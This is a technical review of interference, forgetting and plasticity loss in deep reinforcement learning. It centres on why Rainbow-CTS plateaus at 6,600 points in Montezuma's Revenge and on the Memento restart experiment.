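The function σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a probability. Raising θ₃ helps in context 1 and hurts in context 2, and this one shared number is enough to produce interference.

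The agent learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely after it has earned a reward. On average, its updates follow the gradient of J, which is the direction in which small changes to the three numbers raise J fastest. The slope of σ at a probability J is J(1 − J). Writing a for J₁(1 − J₁) and b for J₂(1 − J₂), the two gradients are

∇J₁ = a · (1, 0, 1)
∇J₂ = b · (0, 1, −1)

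Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine of the angle between these gradients. A cosine of 1 means that the two components call for the same change, 0 that they do not affect each other, and −1 that they call for opposite changes. Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding up gives −ab, and their lengths are √2·a and √2·b, so

ρ = −ab / (√2·a × √2·b) = −1/2

The conflict is equally strong at every point of training. Since the agent moves along the sum of the two gradients, each component changes at the rate

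dJ₁/dt = 2a² − ab
dJ₂/dt = 2b² − ab

Here t is training time, in the limit of very small steps. The squared term is a component's gain from its own data, and ab is its loss from the other component's updates. Because the gain is quadratic, a component with little success gains very little, while its loss also depends on how fast the other component is learning.

| J₁ | J₂ | Change in J₁ | Change in J₂ | Total |
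|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.0081 | +0.0081 | 0.0162 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.0625 | +0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | +0.1025 | −0.0063 | 0.0962 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | +0.0153 | −0.0007 | 0.0146 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | +0.0001 | +0.0001 | 0.0002 |

In the third row, a is 0.25 and b is 0.09. The first component gains 0.125 from its own data and loses 0.0225, while the second gains only 0.0162 and loses the same 0.0225. Total performance rises quickly, so someone watching only the score would not notice that the second component is getting worse.

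### How the flat stretches arise

The second component gets worse whenever b is less than half of a. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region, and a matching region exists for the first component. An agent that starts at (0.5, 0.1) stays in the region until J₁ reaches about 0.81, while J₂ falls from 0.1 to about 0.084. This loss is mild, but more lopsided starts lead to larger ones. If both probabilities start near zero, the agent is in a winner-take-all region whenever one is less than half the other. If every direction away from (0, 0) is equally likely, this happens in about 59 per cent of cases.

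The slowdown comes later, once the leading component is nearly learned. Both a and b are zero at the four corners of the square of possible performances, so learning stops there. An agent near (0, 0) moves away from that corner, and (1, 1) is the goal. The other two corners, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are saddle points, which learning paths approach from one direction and leave in another. An agent with J₂ close to zero moves towards (1, 0) as it perfects the first component. It can then leave only by improving the second component, at a rate of roughly 2J₂².

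At that rate, small differences in J₂ can add a lot of training time. With J₁ already at 1, raising J₂ from 0.1 to 0.5 takes about 7 units of training time. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 47, and from 0.001 to 0.01 about 450.

Schaul and colleagues define a plateau as a point where progress is slowest before it speeds up again. In the bandit, plateaus lie on the outer parts of the line J₂ = 1 − J₁, where J₁ is below about 0.37 or above about 0.63. Along the whole line, a equals b and total progress is 2a². At the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), total progress is 0.125, the fastest it gets on the path where both components improve together. At (0.99, 0.01), it is about 0.0002, more than 600 times slower.

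### The same problem with a teacher

Supervised learning removes the coupling because a teacher supplies the right action in every context, so the agent doesn't have to find it by chance first. The usual training rule then divides each gradient by the current probability of success, which changes the factor J(1 − J) to 1 − J. At a success rate of 0.01, that factor is 0.99 instead of 0.0099.

The interference is still −1/2, but it now favours the weaker component. At (0.99, 0.01), J₂ rises at about 0.0195 and J₁ falls at about 0.0096, so the agent loses a little performance on the stronger component as it improves on the weaker one. There are no saddle points, and the supervised objective has no plateaus.

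Schaul and colleagues extend the comparison to any component whose gradient is a direction multiplied by a factor f(J) that depends on performance J. If f(0) is zero, the agent learns nothing from a component on which it has no success, and a saddle point exists. Adding random actions raises f(0). If the agent has two actions and makes a tenth of its choices at random, it takes the right action at least 5 per cent of the time, so f(0) rises from 0 to 0.05.

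The result for supervised learning holds for the bandit but not for neural networks in general. Schaul and colleagues cite earlier work on deep linear networks, a simplified kind of network that learns patterns one at a time, with plateaus between them, even though its training is supervised throughout. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes similar behaviour in networks that start with very small weights. Training moves from one saddle point to the next, and the error alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops. A plateau in a deep agent's learning is therefore not enough to establish that the data the agent collected caused it.

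### Simulations with two and eight components

Schaul and colleagues also simulated the bandit with individual random samples. Each run began with a total performance of 0.2 out of a possible 2, and about 20 per cent passed through a plateau where progress fell to 0.00001 or less. When they followed the exact equations from the same starting level, half of the paths passed through a plateau flat enough to make learning about ten times slower than on the balanced path. Results were similar with deeper or wider networks.

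Four changes each removed the effect. Training a separate network for each context ended the interference, as did using a tabular policy, which stores its preferences for each context separately. Choosing training actions uniformly at random and using supervised learning each ended the coupling.

Even with separate networks, an agent that starts with a 1 per cent success rate in one context learns slowly there, because the data it collects there contains few successes. Separating the networks only stops progress in other contexts from lowering that rate further.

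With eight contexts, a typical run learned about three components before its first plateau and then the rest one at a time. Each plateau lasted much longer than the one before, and the lengths appeared to grow exponentially. Schaul and colleagues offer two explanations. Performance on the last component may have fallen during every earlier stage, so that it starts its own stage far below its initial level. Or the components already learned may keep reversing the changes needed to learn the new one, except for the few changes that harm none of the learned components. Both explanations seem plausible, and the simulations do not show which is right. The eight contexts were a severe case, because every pair of components interfered.

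### From the bandit to Montezuma's Revenge

All the experiments in "Ray Interference" use bandits. Schaul and colleagues cite Montezuma's Revenge as a game in which a competent agent has to do well in many rooms, but say that adding up the components "may not be a perfect fit". They expect the components to compete in a deep agent over what the network memorises, how it represents the screen and where its value estimates are accurate, as well as over the choice of action. They also say that learning one component can help another, and that many deep agents show no plateaus. Fedus and colleagues treated the model's link to Montezuma's Revenge as a conjecture to test.

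One obvious mismatch is that the bandit presents both contexts equally often, while an agent in the game sees the second room only after getting out of the first. The equations can be adapted to cover this. Suppose context 2 appears only after a correct choice in context 1. The expected score is then J₁ + J₁J₂, and the second component changes at the rate

dJ₂/dt = 2J₁b² − (1 + J₂)ab

At (0.5, 0.1) this is −0.0167, a fall more than twice as fast as the −0.0063 in the original bandit. Putting the stages in order makes this kind of stall worse because the agent gets less data from the second stage, which it often fails to reach, and because the first stage becomes more important when later points depend on it.

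The model also produces a different kind of stall, in which J₁ is zero and stays there whatever J₂ is. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a related result. In a chain of states with a reward only at the far end, the gradient from some starting policies is exponentially small in the length of the chain. Plain Rainbow's score of about zero resembles this case, because the agent has hardly any success for another component to undo. Ray interference is a better candidate explanation for the stall at 6,600 points, where the agent has mastered several rooms and has to learn another without forgetting them.

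Rainbow's learning method is a bigger mismatch with the model. Rainbow learns action values from a replay buffer and has no softmax policy whose gradient vanishes when success is rare. Fedus and colleagues point out that it fits fixed targets between refreshes of its target network, which is supervised learning. Any coupling must therefore come mainly from the contents of the buffer. If an agent makes one in 10,000 decisions beyond its usual stopping point, only about 100 of the million decisions it stores come from there, and the network trains mostly on decisions made before that point.

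Schaul and colleagues say that learning from data the current policy did not produce can weaken the coupling, and they list prioritised replay, exploratory experience and denser rewards as other possible remedies. Rainbow-CTS already uses some form of all of these but still stalls. Either these measures are too weak to end the coupling, or something else causes the stall. Value learning may also add coupling, since Schaul and colleagues suspect that temporal-difference estimates improve faster where the next state's value is already accurate.

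### Plateaus without interference

Other models produce long delays with no conflict between components. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) solve a model in which an agent learns by policy gradient to reach a target and earns a large reward only when it ends up close. If its first attempts land far from the target, learning time grows exponentially with the square of the distance. Learning takes more than 50 times as long when those attempts land five target widths away instead of four.

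In the model, the number of moves before the reward has almost no effect on how long the agent takes to learn to reach the target. This result may not carry over to Montezuma's Revenge. The model's agent chooses all its moves in advance, only its end point determines whether it hits the target, and no single mistake ends the attempt. In the game, the agent can lose a life through one bad jump on the way to the key.

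A policy can also get stuck within a single context. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) consider an agent choosing among three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, starting with a 1 per cent chance of choosing the best. Ordinary policy gradient needs more than 7,000 updates to escape a poor choice. An agent that nearly always takes one inferior action rarely tries the best one, and an occasional worse action makes its usual choice look good by comparison. Their remedy, which reduces the influence of rare bad actions, provably works when each state has its own parameters, but they give a counterexample in which it fails when states share parameters.

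Uneven difficulty is another possible cause. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analyse a simplified language model that trains on problems of different lengths and receives a reward only for a correct final answer. The model learns the short problems first. If the next length is only moderately greater, it keeps improving smoothly, but if the next length is much greater, it plateaus for a long time and then improves suddenly. Montezuma's Revenge also has large gaps between rewards, so learning in steps would not by itself be evidence that the game's stages interfere with each other.

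### Interference in language models

Researchers have since looked for interference between tasks in language models, with mixed results. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model with four billion parameters on one easy and one hard problem. When the two problems were unrelated, the model learned the easy one quickly but took much longer to solve the hard one than when it trained on that problem alone. They attribute this to ray interference. Giving the model the opening of a human-written solution sped up learning on the hard problem, much as starting an agent in a later room might.

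Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, found almost no conflict between tasks in a smaller model. They trained it separately on mathematics, science, logic and code, and compared the resulting changes to its parameters. The cosine between changes for different tasks was about 0.00001 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.1 to 1 after supervised fine-tuning. Sharing a network therefore does not guarantee the bandit's value of −1/2. But this model already had broad abilities and needed only tiny adjustments, while an Atari agent starts from random weights and has to learn everything, so the result is weak evidence about Rainbow.

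### Proposed remedies and tests

Schaul and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce interference. The network can have separate modules or outputs for different components, training can block conflicting updates, or part of the network can be reserved for components learned late. Another option is to train one network per component and then teach a single network to imitate them all. Most of these methods require knowing where one component ends and the next begins. Schaul and colleagues do not test the proposals on deep agents, and they warn that choosing training tasks by recent progress could make the problem worse by favouring whatever the agent is already learning.

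To detect the problem, they recommend looking at individual runs, since averaging tends to hide plateaus, and checking whether some components stall while others improve. An experimenter can then change the network or hold the training data fixed and see whether the plateau disappears. Training separate networks on the same fixed data is a more direct check for interference. Fedus and colleagues separated learning in a different way in Montezuma's Revenge, by having a second agent with its own network play the part of the game beyond the plateau.

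## The restart experiment: a second agent begins where the first one stalled

If training on new rooms damages what an agent knows about old ones, an agent that never has to play the old rooms should get further. Fedus and colleagues tested this idea in their Memento experiment, at the 6,600-point score where Rainbow-CTS plateaus.

The first agent reached its plateau early in a run of 200 million frames. The researchers then started every episode of the second agent from the game state where the first had stalled, instead of from the first room, so the second agent trained only on what lies beyond the plateau. It had the same design as the first agent but its own network, so nothing it learned could change how the first agent behaved in the earlier rooms.

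Fedus and colleagues tried two versions of the second agent, one starting with a copy of the first agent's weights and the other with random weights. Both quickly passed 6,600 points. The random version's success means that an agent can progress past the plateau without knowing anything about the earlier rooms. The copied weights could still learn after 200 million frames, which is evidence against plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn anything new.

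The highest score was 14,500. If the saved state includes the score counter, as seems likely, the second agent added 7,900 points to the 6,600 it started with. The 14,500 is not comparable with other agents' average scores because it is a maximum, which the researchers attribute to "repeated resets", and because no agent earned it by playing from the first room.

### Why Fedus and colleagues blame interference

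They propose that the first agent does learn about the frontier, but forgets how to reach it as a result. Suppose that on a ledge in an early room the network predicts a value of 0.50 for jumping and 0.48 for walking left. Later the agent finds that walking left is useful in a similar-looking room near the frontier. Training on that experience raises the prediction for walking left in both rooms. On the ledge it rises to 0.51, which is now higher than the value for jumping, so Joe walks off and dies. The agent has to relearn the early room before it can reach the frontier again, and relearning may undo what it just learned at the frontier.

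The second agent had advantages besides freedom from interference. Together, the two agents had twice as much training and twice as many network weights as one. To test whether these two advantages could explain the second agent's success, Fedus and colleagues trained Rainbow-CTS for longer than 200 million frames and, separately, widened its network to match the capacity of two. Neither change reliably took the score above the plateau.

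They repeated both tests with n-step returns of one, three (Rainbow's usual number) and ten steps, running each setting five times. None of the settings helped, although a higher one might have if the agent had stalled because value spread too slowly to earlier decisions.

To rule out poor exploration as the cause of the plateau, *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games* examines the first agent's replay buffer, which already contained experience from beyond that point. The paper concludes that the agent had reached the later part of the game but could not learn from it without getting worse at the earlier parts.

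The same procedure gave mixed results in three other hard exploration games. The second agent improved on the first in Gravitar and Venture. The researchers list Private Eye as a third success in the main text, but report a slight decrease for that game in an appendix. They blame its countdown timer. A saved state includes the time left, so an agent that starts late has less time to score. They add that the second agent's scores were more stable than the first's.

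### The same test on the other Atari games

Fedus and colleagues then applied the experiment to the whole Atari collection, using agents without an exploration bonus. To choose the restart state automatically, they took a stretch of play from the trained agent's replay buffer, calculated the running score at each moment, and picked the first moment when it reached its maximum. If the running score was 0, 100, 100, 400, 400, the second agent would start at the fourth moment.

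| Change to the agent | Median change in score |
|---|---|
| Rainbow, restarted from one state | +25.0% |
| DQN, restarted from one state | +17% |
| Rainbow, restarted from several states | +11.9% |
| Rainbow, trained for 400 million frames instead of 200 million | +3.3% |
| Rainbow, with double network capacity | +7.4% in the main text, no gain in an appendix caption |

The Rainbow restart raised the score in 75 per cent of games and the DQN restart in 73.8 per cent. The two figures for double capacity describe the same graph, so one is probably a mistake, but both are far below 25 per cent.

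The gains extended to games without separate rooms, such as Asterix and the brick-breaking game Breakout. The second agent made little progress in Pong or Q*bert. Fedus and colleagues say that most failures came from a badly chosen restart state, from which the agent sometimes had no escape. This is plausible, because an agent may score its last points just before an unavoidable death.

Starting from several states with the highest score largely avoids this trap, and a larger share of games improved. The median gain was smaller, however, which the researchers attribute to the harder task of learning to play from many positions. Part of the 25 per cent may therefore come from practising one exact situation. The saved state in Montezuma's Revenge also fixes how many lives and keys Joe has, while an agent that plays from the first room may arrive with fewer.

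The restarted Rainbow also learned quickly, needing only 5 million frames to match the median gain that the original agent made from 200 million extra frames. The 5 million figure excludes the first agent's 200 million frames of training, which produced the restart state. It is therefore a good measure of how fast an agent can learn beyond a plateau, but not of how many frames it needs to learn a whole game.

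The choice of restart state may also inflate the gain. An agent's best stretch of play is usually better than its average one, so a second agent that begins at the best point has an advantage if its total is compared with the first agent's average. It could then score higher without learning much. This is less of a concern in Montezuma's Revenge, where the researchers compared later scores with the original agent's best score.

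Rainbow did slightly better with copied weights than with random ones, whereas DQN did slightly better with random weights. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar comparison to define plasticity loss. A network has lost plasticity if it does worse on new data after earlier training than it would have if trained on the new data alone. By that standard, DQN shows a small loss across the collection and Rainbow shows none. The small gap between copied and random weights also suggests that what an agent learns early in a game is of limited use later.

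The restart experiment requires a first agent that has already scored points. If the first agent has scored nothing, its highest total is the zero it started with, so the rule for choosing a restart state sends the second agent back to the start of the game. The experiment therefore can't explain why plain Rainbow scores about zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

### What else a restart changes

The result supports interference only if no other difference between the two agents could explain it. The tests of longer training and larger networks rule out two differences, and copying the first agent's weights into the second largely rules out the possibility that the first network had lost its ability to learn. However, the second agent also gets far more experience beyond the point where the first one stalled, because it starts there instead of having to reach it in every episode.

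The journey to the plateau can use up most of the first agent's training. Suppose the agent gets safely through each of eight rooms 90 per cent of the time. It then gets through all eight in only 43 per cent of its games. If the journey takes 600 decisions and Joe survives for another 50, less than 8 per cent of the decisions in even these successful games are made beyond the plateau, compared with 100 per cent for the second agent. With these numbers, the first agent would need at least 13 times as many frames as the second to get the same amount of experience beyond the plateau, so doubling its training would not be a fair test. The second agent's fortyfold advantage in speed across the Atari games could likewise come from lack of interference, more relevant experience, or both.

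A restart also changes what the network is trying to get right. Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Restart Distributions*, explain this with a common measure of error for predicted action values:

L(w) = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ π(a|s) · (q(s, a) − q̂(s, a; w))²

Here q is the true value of an action, q̂ is the prediction of a network with parameters w, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The factor ρ(s) weights the error in each state s by how often the agent visits it. If an agent spends 5 per cent of its time beyond the plateau, errors there get 5 per cent of the total weight. Starting every episode at the plateau raises that share to 100 per cent.

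These weights would matter less in a table with a separate entry for each state, because correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged. Making a network's predictions more accurate in one place often makes them less accurate elsewhere. Changing the starting states therefore helps partly by reducing this trade-off, so this explanation overlaps with interference. It still suggests a different remedy, since a single network might improve if it began more episodes near the frontier.

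Tavakoli and colleagues found that restarts can help without a second network. They trained PPO on four simulated robot tasks, with 10 per cent of its experience coming from episodes that began in states the agent had already visited. Performance improved in all four tasks, most where exploration was hard. In support, they cite a 2002 theoretical result by Kakade and Langford that, under certain conditions, starting from a more even spread of states improves learning on the original task.

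Restarts had worked in Montezuma's Revenge before the Memento experiment. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) started a standard agent's episodes from selected moments in one expert game, and the agent reached a high score. They described this as bypassing the exploration problem. Fedus and colleagues used much the same method but concluded that exploration was not the problem. They do acknowledge a close connection with Go-Explore, a method that returns to the boundary of what an agent knows and explores from there.

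Their argument that the first agent did not stall for lack of exploration depends on its replay buffer, and this is the weakest part of the argument. They report that the buffer held experience from beyond the plateau, but not how much or what happened in it. They also describe the first agent as stuck in one room and unable to score more. If it never scored above the plateau, its buffer cannot have contained any of the points beyond it. The second agent found those points, so it must have explored further. Interference may be the reason the first agent didn't, but the contents of its buffer do not establish that.

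An agent may fail to learn even from a buffer with plenty of useful experience. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of Double DQN agents on Atari games. One agent played, and the other learned from the same samples in the same order without choosing any of the actions. The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well, although the same data was sufficient for the active agent. When they copied a trained agent and trained the copy only on games played by the frozen original, the copy rapidly got worse in all but the easiest games.

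The likely cause is that a network can overestimate the value of actions that its data seldom include. An agent that plays for itself can try such an action, get a poor result and correct its estimate, which a passive agent cannot do. When Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent collect 10 to 20 per cent of its own data, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50 per cent it disappeared. The comparison with Rainbow-CTS is loose, because that agent collected all of its own experience, but an agent that rarely reaches the frontier also has few chances to correct its mistakes there.

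The exploration bonus is another possible difference. Fedus and colleagues describe copying the network's weights, but do not mention the density model that computes the bonus. If the second agent began with a new density model, the screens beyond the plateau would again have earned it a large bonus, even if the first agent's bonus there had already faded. The second agent may also have begun with a period of mostly random actions. Either difference could have helped it find the next reward. Copying the density model and the exploration schedule along with the weights would have shown whether either did.

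Separating interference from the effects of the journey to the plateau would require two further agents, neither of which the 2020 paper includes. One would use a single network for the whole game but begin some episodes at the plateau. If it also got past 6,600 points, a second network would not be necessary. The other would begin every episode in the first room but switch to a separate network at the plateau. If that agent got further, the restart would not be necessary, and interference would be the better explanation.

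Burda and colleagues' RND agent averaged more than 6,600 points starting from the first room with one network, which is a reason to doubt that interference sets a hard limit. However, it had far more training than Rainbow-CTS and a different learning method, and interference could still have slowed it down. If so, the plateau at 6,600 is better understood as a point where Rainbow-CTS learns too slowly to make visible progress than as a limit on what any single network can score.

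### Training in the opposite order

No one seems to have published a replication of the Memento experiment in Montezuma's Revenge. The closest experiment, in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), reverses the order of training. The researchers first trained a PPO agent on a version of the game without the first room, then continued its training on the full game. They measured how often it succeeded when placed directly in various later rooms.

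The agent's performance in those rooms dropped sharply just after the second phase of training began. An agent trained with an extra term in its objective, which made it keep imitating its earlier behaviour, largely avoided the drop, except in room 14. This is better evidence of forgetting than a flat score, because the researchers tested the later rooms directly, without the agent having to reach them first.

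The agent still kept some of what it had learned. With or without the extra term, it got out of the first room quickly despite never having seen it, while an agent trained from scratch took a long time to escape the first two rooms. Experience in one part of the game can therefore help in another. The forgetting could also happen without any direct conflict between rooms, because an agent that has just started playing from the first room seldom reaches the later ones and so stops practising them. Interference in this sense is hard to separate from a shortage of frontier experience, since the shortage may allow the forgetting.

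### Separate networks for separate stages

If interference causes the plateau, giving each stage its own network should remove it without any restarts. Fedus and colleagues had tried this in an earlier version of the work, a 2019 workshop talk called *MEMENTO*. They divided Montezuma's Revenge by score and learned action values separately for each part. They report that this group of networks learned better than the original agent, though the abstract gives no score.

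This result supports interference more directly than the restart does. The researchers describe the agent as learning end to end, which suggests that it started in the first room and had to reach the frontier itself. If so, its advantage must have come from the separate networks or from their greater total capacity. To address capacity, the researchers used distillation, training a single network of the original size to reproduce the outputs of the separate networks. The single network was able to learn what the group had learned, so the original agent had enough capacity for a better solution but failed to find it.

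Distillation doesn't explain why the first agent stalled. The single network learned from teachers that could already play the later stages, so it had good targets for every stage without having to discover anything. The first agent's difficulty might have been interference or collecting the right experience. The 2020 paper omits both the group of networks and the distillation, and relies on restarts and on measurements of how training on one stage changes prediction errors in others.

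The idea of dividing a game by score came from text adventures, which are played by typing commands. In *Algorithmic Improvements for Deep Reinforcement Learning applied to Interactive Fiction*, Jain, Fedus and colleagues (2019) built an agent with a shared network for reading the text and several output parts, or heads, for estimating action values. The agent chose a head based on the current score. Points in these games usually mark a completed task, and the tasks come in a nearly fixed order, so the score is a reasonable guide to the player's progress.

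They tested the agent on seven specially built games about collecting ingredients for a salad. It learned faster with separate heads than with a single set of action values, but even their best agent did not solve the harder games in the time allowed. They say the division should help because each head has to fit only part of the data, which would also reduce interference. The agent can also use the score to infer things the latest text may not show, such as whether it has already picked up an object in another room.

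This extra information also complicates the result in Montezuma's Revenge. Rainbow's input is only the last four screens, which may not show which doors Joe has opened elsewhere. Choosing the network by score gives an agent a clue about this. An experimenter could measure how much the clue helps by giving the score to a single network as an additional input. If that worked as well as separate networks, missing information would be a better explanation than interference.

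Score is also an imperfect way to divide this game. Gems and enemies bring optional points, so a player's score does not reliably show which room the player is in. An agent that reached the same room with different scores would have to learn it several times, in separate networks that cannot share what they learn.

*Catastrophic Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that groups similar states as it plays, without using the score, and has a separate output head for each group. Distillation keeps the shared part of the network from drifting too far from what it has already learned. The method improved results on simple control tasks and on six Atari games, including Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Montezuma's Revenge was not among them, and none of the six requires getting through a long series of rooms. The study is therefore evidence that dividing a network can help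 in general, but not that it would get Rainbow-CTS past 6,600 points.

More recent work has moved away from dividing networks by stage. Lintunen and Machado's 2026 agent has three networks, but they are divided by function. One chooses what to do, one learns skills, and one learns how situations are connected. A single network still estimates action values for every room.

Complete separation would also have a drawback, because training on one stage requires information about later ones. In the Memento experiment, the first agent is not trained on the points that the second one collects, so it gets no reward for arriving at the frontier with more lives or for saving a key that Joe will need ten rooms later. Separate networks can pass this information back if the network for one stage uses the next network's predictions as its targets at the boundary, but errors in the later network then affect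 the earlier one too.

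## Measurements of forgetting and of lost ability to learn

Fedus and colleagues tested whether training a single network on one room damages what it has learned about another. If it does, the network's predictions for the other room should get worse, even if the score has not changed yet. This test avoids a weakness of their restart experiment, in which the second agent had far more experience beyond the plateau.

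### Prediction errors in other parts of the game

They divided each game into segments by score, so that all states with the same score belong together. In Montezuma's Revenge they used the first five segments, whose boundaries include picking up the first key and leaving the first room. The agent was presumably Rainbow-CTS, since plain Rainbow hardly ever gets past the first segment. The measurement goes as follows:

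1. Stop updating the target network, so that the target for each stored step stays the same.
2. Train the main network only on steps from one segment.
3. Compare its TD errors in every segment before and after this training.

Because the target network is frozen, the TD error can rise only if the network's own prediction changes, whereas in normal training it can also rise because the target has moved. Repeating the procedure for each segment fills a matrix, with a row for each segment used in training and a column for each segment tested. For example, if training on segment 2 raises the average error in segment 1 from 0.010 to 0.013, the entry in row 2, column 1 is +30 per cent.

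In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any one of the five segments lowered the error there and raised it in the other four. In Pong, training on one segment mostly lowered errors in all of them, which makes sense because the ball behaves the same way whatever the score. Q*bert resembled Pong, except that errors in its opening segment consistently rose. In Breakout, training on one segment often raised errors in others, and training on later segments raised errors in earlier ones more than the reverse.

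Because the researchers chose the training data, the results are causal evidence that learning about one part of Montezuma's Revenge makes the network's predictions worse in others. They are weaker evidence about the score. If training raised the predicted value of every action on a ledge by 0.1, the error there could grow while the agent kept choosing the same action. Training on one segment alone is also harsher than normal training, where a batch can mix segments and repair some of the damage.

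The evidence linking interference to plateaus comes from only four hand-picked games, so it can't establish a general relation. The results do fit the pattern interference would produce, since restarts had helped in Montezuma's Revenge and Breakout, where errors rose, but not much in Pong and Q*bert, where errors mostly fell.

### What the agent replays

How much damage normal training repairs depends on which experience the agent replays. Fedus and colleagues recorded how often Rainbow drew its training samples from each of the five segments. At first, nearly all the samples came from the first segment because the agent had not got further. Later, the agent trained on all the segments at once, and then almost only on the last one. With still longer training, the sampling shifted back and forth between segments.

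A replay buffer is meant to prevent forgetting by mixing old and new experience. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) cites earlier work showing that forgetting occurs even within a single task and that a large buffer largely masks it. Rainbow's buffer holds a million steps of four frames each, which is only 2 per cent of a 200-million-frame run.

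Prioritised replay can make the swings larger, because it samples steps with large errors more often. Suppose a newly reached room makes up 10 per cent of the buffer and its errors are nine times as large as those elsewhere. If the agent sampled in strict proportion to error, half of each batch would come from that room. As its errors fell and those in older rooms rose, the agent would shift back to sampling the older rooms more.

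Uniform sampling might not solve the problem. Fedus and colleagues point out that an agent may spend so long at the frontier that experience from there fills its buffer. DQN samples uniformly, and a restart still raised its scores. Prioritised replay could also help by replaying experience from rooms the agent has started to forget. Lintunen and Machado still use it for the network that learns from game points, but sample uniformly for the one that learns skills.

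The replay record comes from observing training, so it cannot show that the swings cause the plateau. A similar pattern appears when researchers control the order of tasks. In *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026), DQN alternated between forgetting and recovery as it cycled through sets of small tasks. In one case it got worse at the first task while training on it, probably because its buffer was still full of samples from the fifth task.

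### Forgetting of later rooms

The reversed-order experiment in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* provides more direct evidence of forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues used PPO with an RND bonus to train an agent on later rooms before training it on the whole game. They number the rooms in the order a player visits them. In their main version, the first phase began in Room 7, where the agent succeeded if it collected a coin, picked up a new item or left through an exit other than the one it had entered by.

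While the agent was learning the first six rooms, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. It reached Room 7 again after about 20 million steps and began to improve there, but its success rate did not return to the earlier level.

Wołczyk and colleagues then tried two ways of protecting the old skill. The first, behavioural cloning, rehearses it. They recorded more than 500 games by a pre-trained agent that scored about 7,000 points, and penalised the new agent whenever its action probabilities on those screens drifted from the recorded ones. The other method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty for changing important weights:

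penalty = Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ* − θᵢ)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's value at the end of the first phase, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on that weight. Both methods kept the success rate in Room 7 close to its original level.

Behavioural cloning also scored higher than ordinary training, and the gap opened at around 20 million steps, when the agent began to enter Room 7. EWC sped up learning but levelled off at a lower score, perhaps because protecting old weights limits how much the network can learn. Rehearsal has since reduced forgetting in language models too, according to *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026).

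EWC preserves the agent's skill in Room 7 without giving it extra practice there, so the forgetting must come from changes to shared weights.

A toy task in the same paper shows how this happens. An agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to carry it home. Its input is −c on the way out and c on the way back, and it steps right with probability σ(w × input + b), where σ turns any number into a probability. The researchers first train it only on the way back. It can learn to walk left in two ways:

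- With w = −3/c and b = 0, it steps left 95 per cent of the time on the way back and right 95 per cent of the time on the way out. It has already solved the whole task.
- With w = 0 and b = −3, it steps left 95 per cent of the time in both directions. To reach the apple it has to raise b, which undoes what it knew about the way back.

The forgetting was worse when c was small, which pushes the agent towards relying on b, and when the apple was further away. In a simulated robot task, the agent also lost more of its skills when it had more to learn before it could use them. Wołczyk and colleagues measured the benefit of earlier training on a scale where 0 means learning no faster than from scratch. For pulling out a peg, the benefit was 0.28 when the agent had to learn one new task first and 0.03 when it had to learn four. With behavioural cloning, it stayed above 0.9. Larger networks did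 not reliably forget less, which is consistent with the finding that extra capacity did not get Rainbow-CTS past its plateau.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the ordinary agent also seemed to lose some of its ability to explore. Late in training, it spent much of its time in Room 9, while the agent trained with behavioural cloning saw a wider variety of rooms.

These results are the clearest evidence of forgetting in this game, but they do not explain the plateau at 6,600 points. Wołczyk and colleagues' agent went about 20 million steps without reaching Room 7, whereas Rainbow-CTS starts every game in the first room and so keeps practising the early rooms it is thought to forget. A closer test would measure Rainbow-CTS's success rate in each early room throughout the plateau. If interference is the cause, that rate should dip whenever training shifts to the frontier.

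### Lost ability to learn

A network can also stall without forgetting anything, if it has lost plasticity, the ability to learn. To tell the two problems apart, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had Rainbow play a repeating sequence of Atari games. Each visit to a game lasted 20 million frames, and they never reset Rainbow's network or buffer. They compared it with a hypothetical agent that forgets everything at each switch and restarts with a new network. That agent would begin every visit with a low score and climb to the same level each time. If forgetting were Rainbow's only problem, it should do at least as well.

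Rainbow generally learned more slowly on each return to a game and finished with a lower score, and in some games it eventually stopped improving. In Alien, the network's weights changed less on each visit, even though its errors remained large. The gradients, which determine the size of the updates, had shrunk, and fewer of the network's units were active. These two changes are connected because Rainbow's units output zero when their input is negative, and a unit that outputs zero passes no gradient to its incoming weights. If this happens on every screen, the unit stops learning.

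The effect was weaker when the tasks were more alike. When Abbas and colleagues switched between versions of one game rather than between games, Rainbow got worse at Breakout, relearned Freeway faster than before, and maintained its performance in all but one version of Space Invaders. The rooms of Montezuma's Revenge share the same controls and much of the same scenery, so severe plasticity loss within the game is not certain.

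Juliani and Ash tested remedies for plasticity loss in Montezuma's Revenge itself, in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They gave RND agents one of two additions. Soft shrink and perturb scales all the weights down slightly after each update and adds a little random noise:

new weights = (1 − β) × current weights + β × fresh random weights

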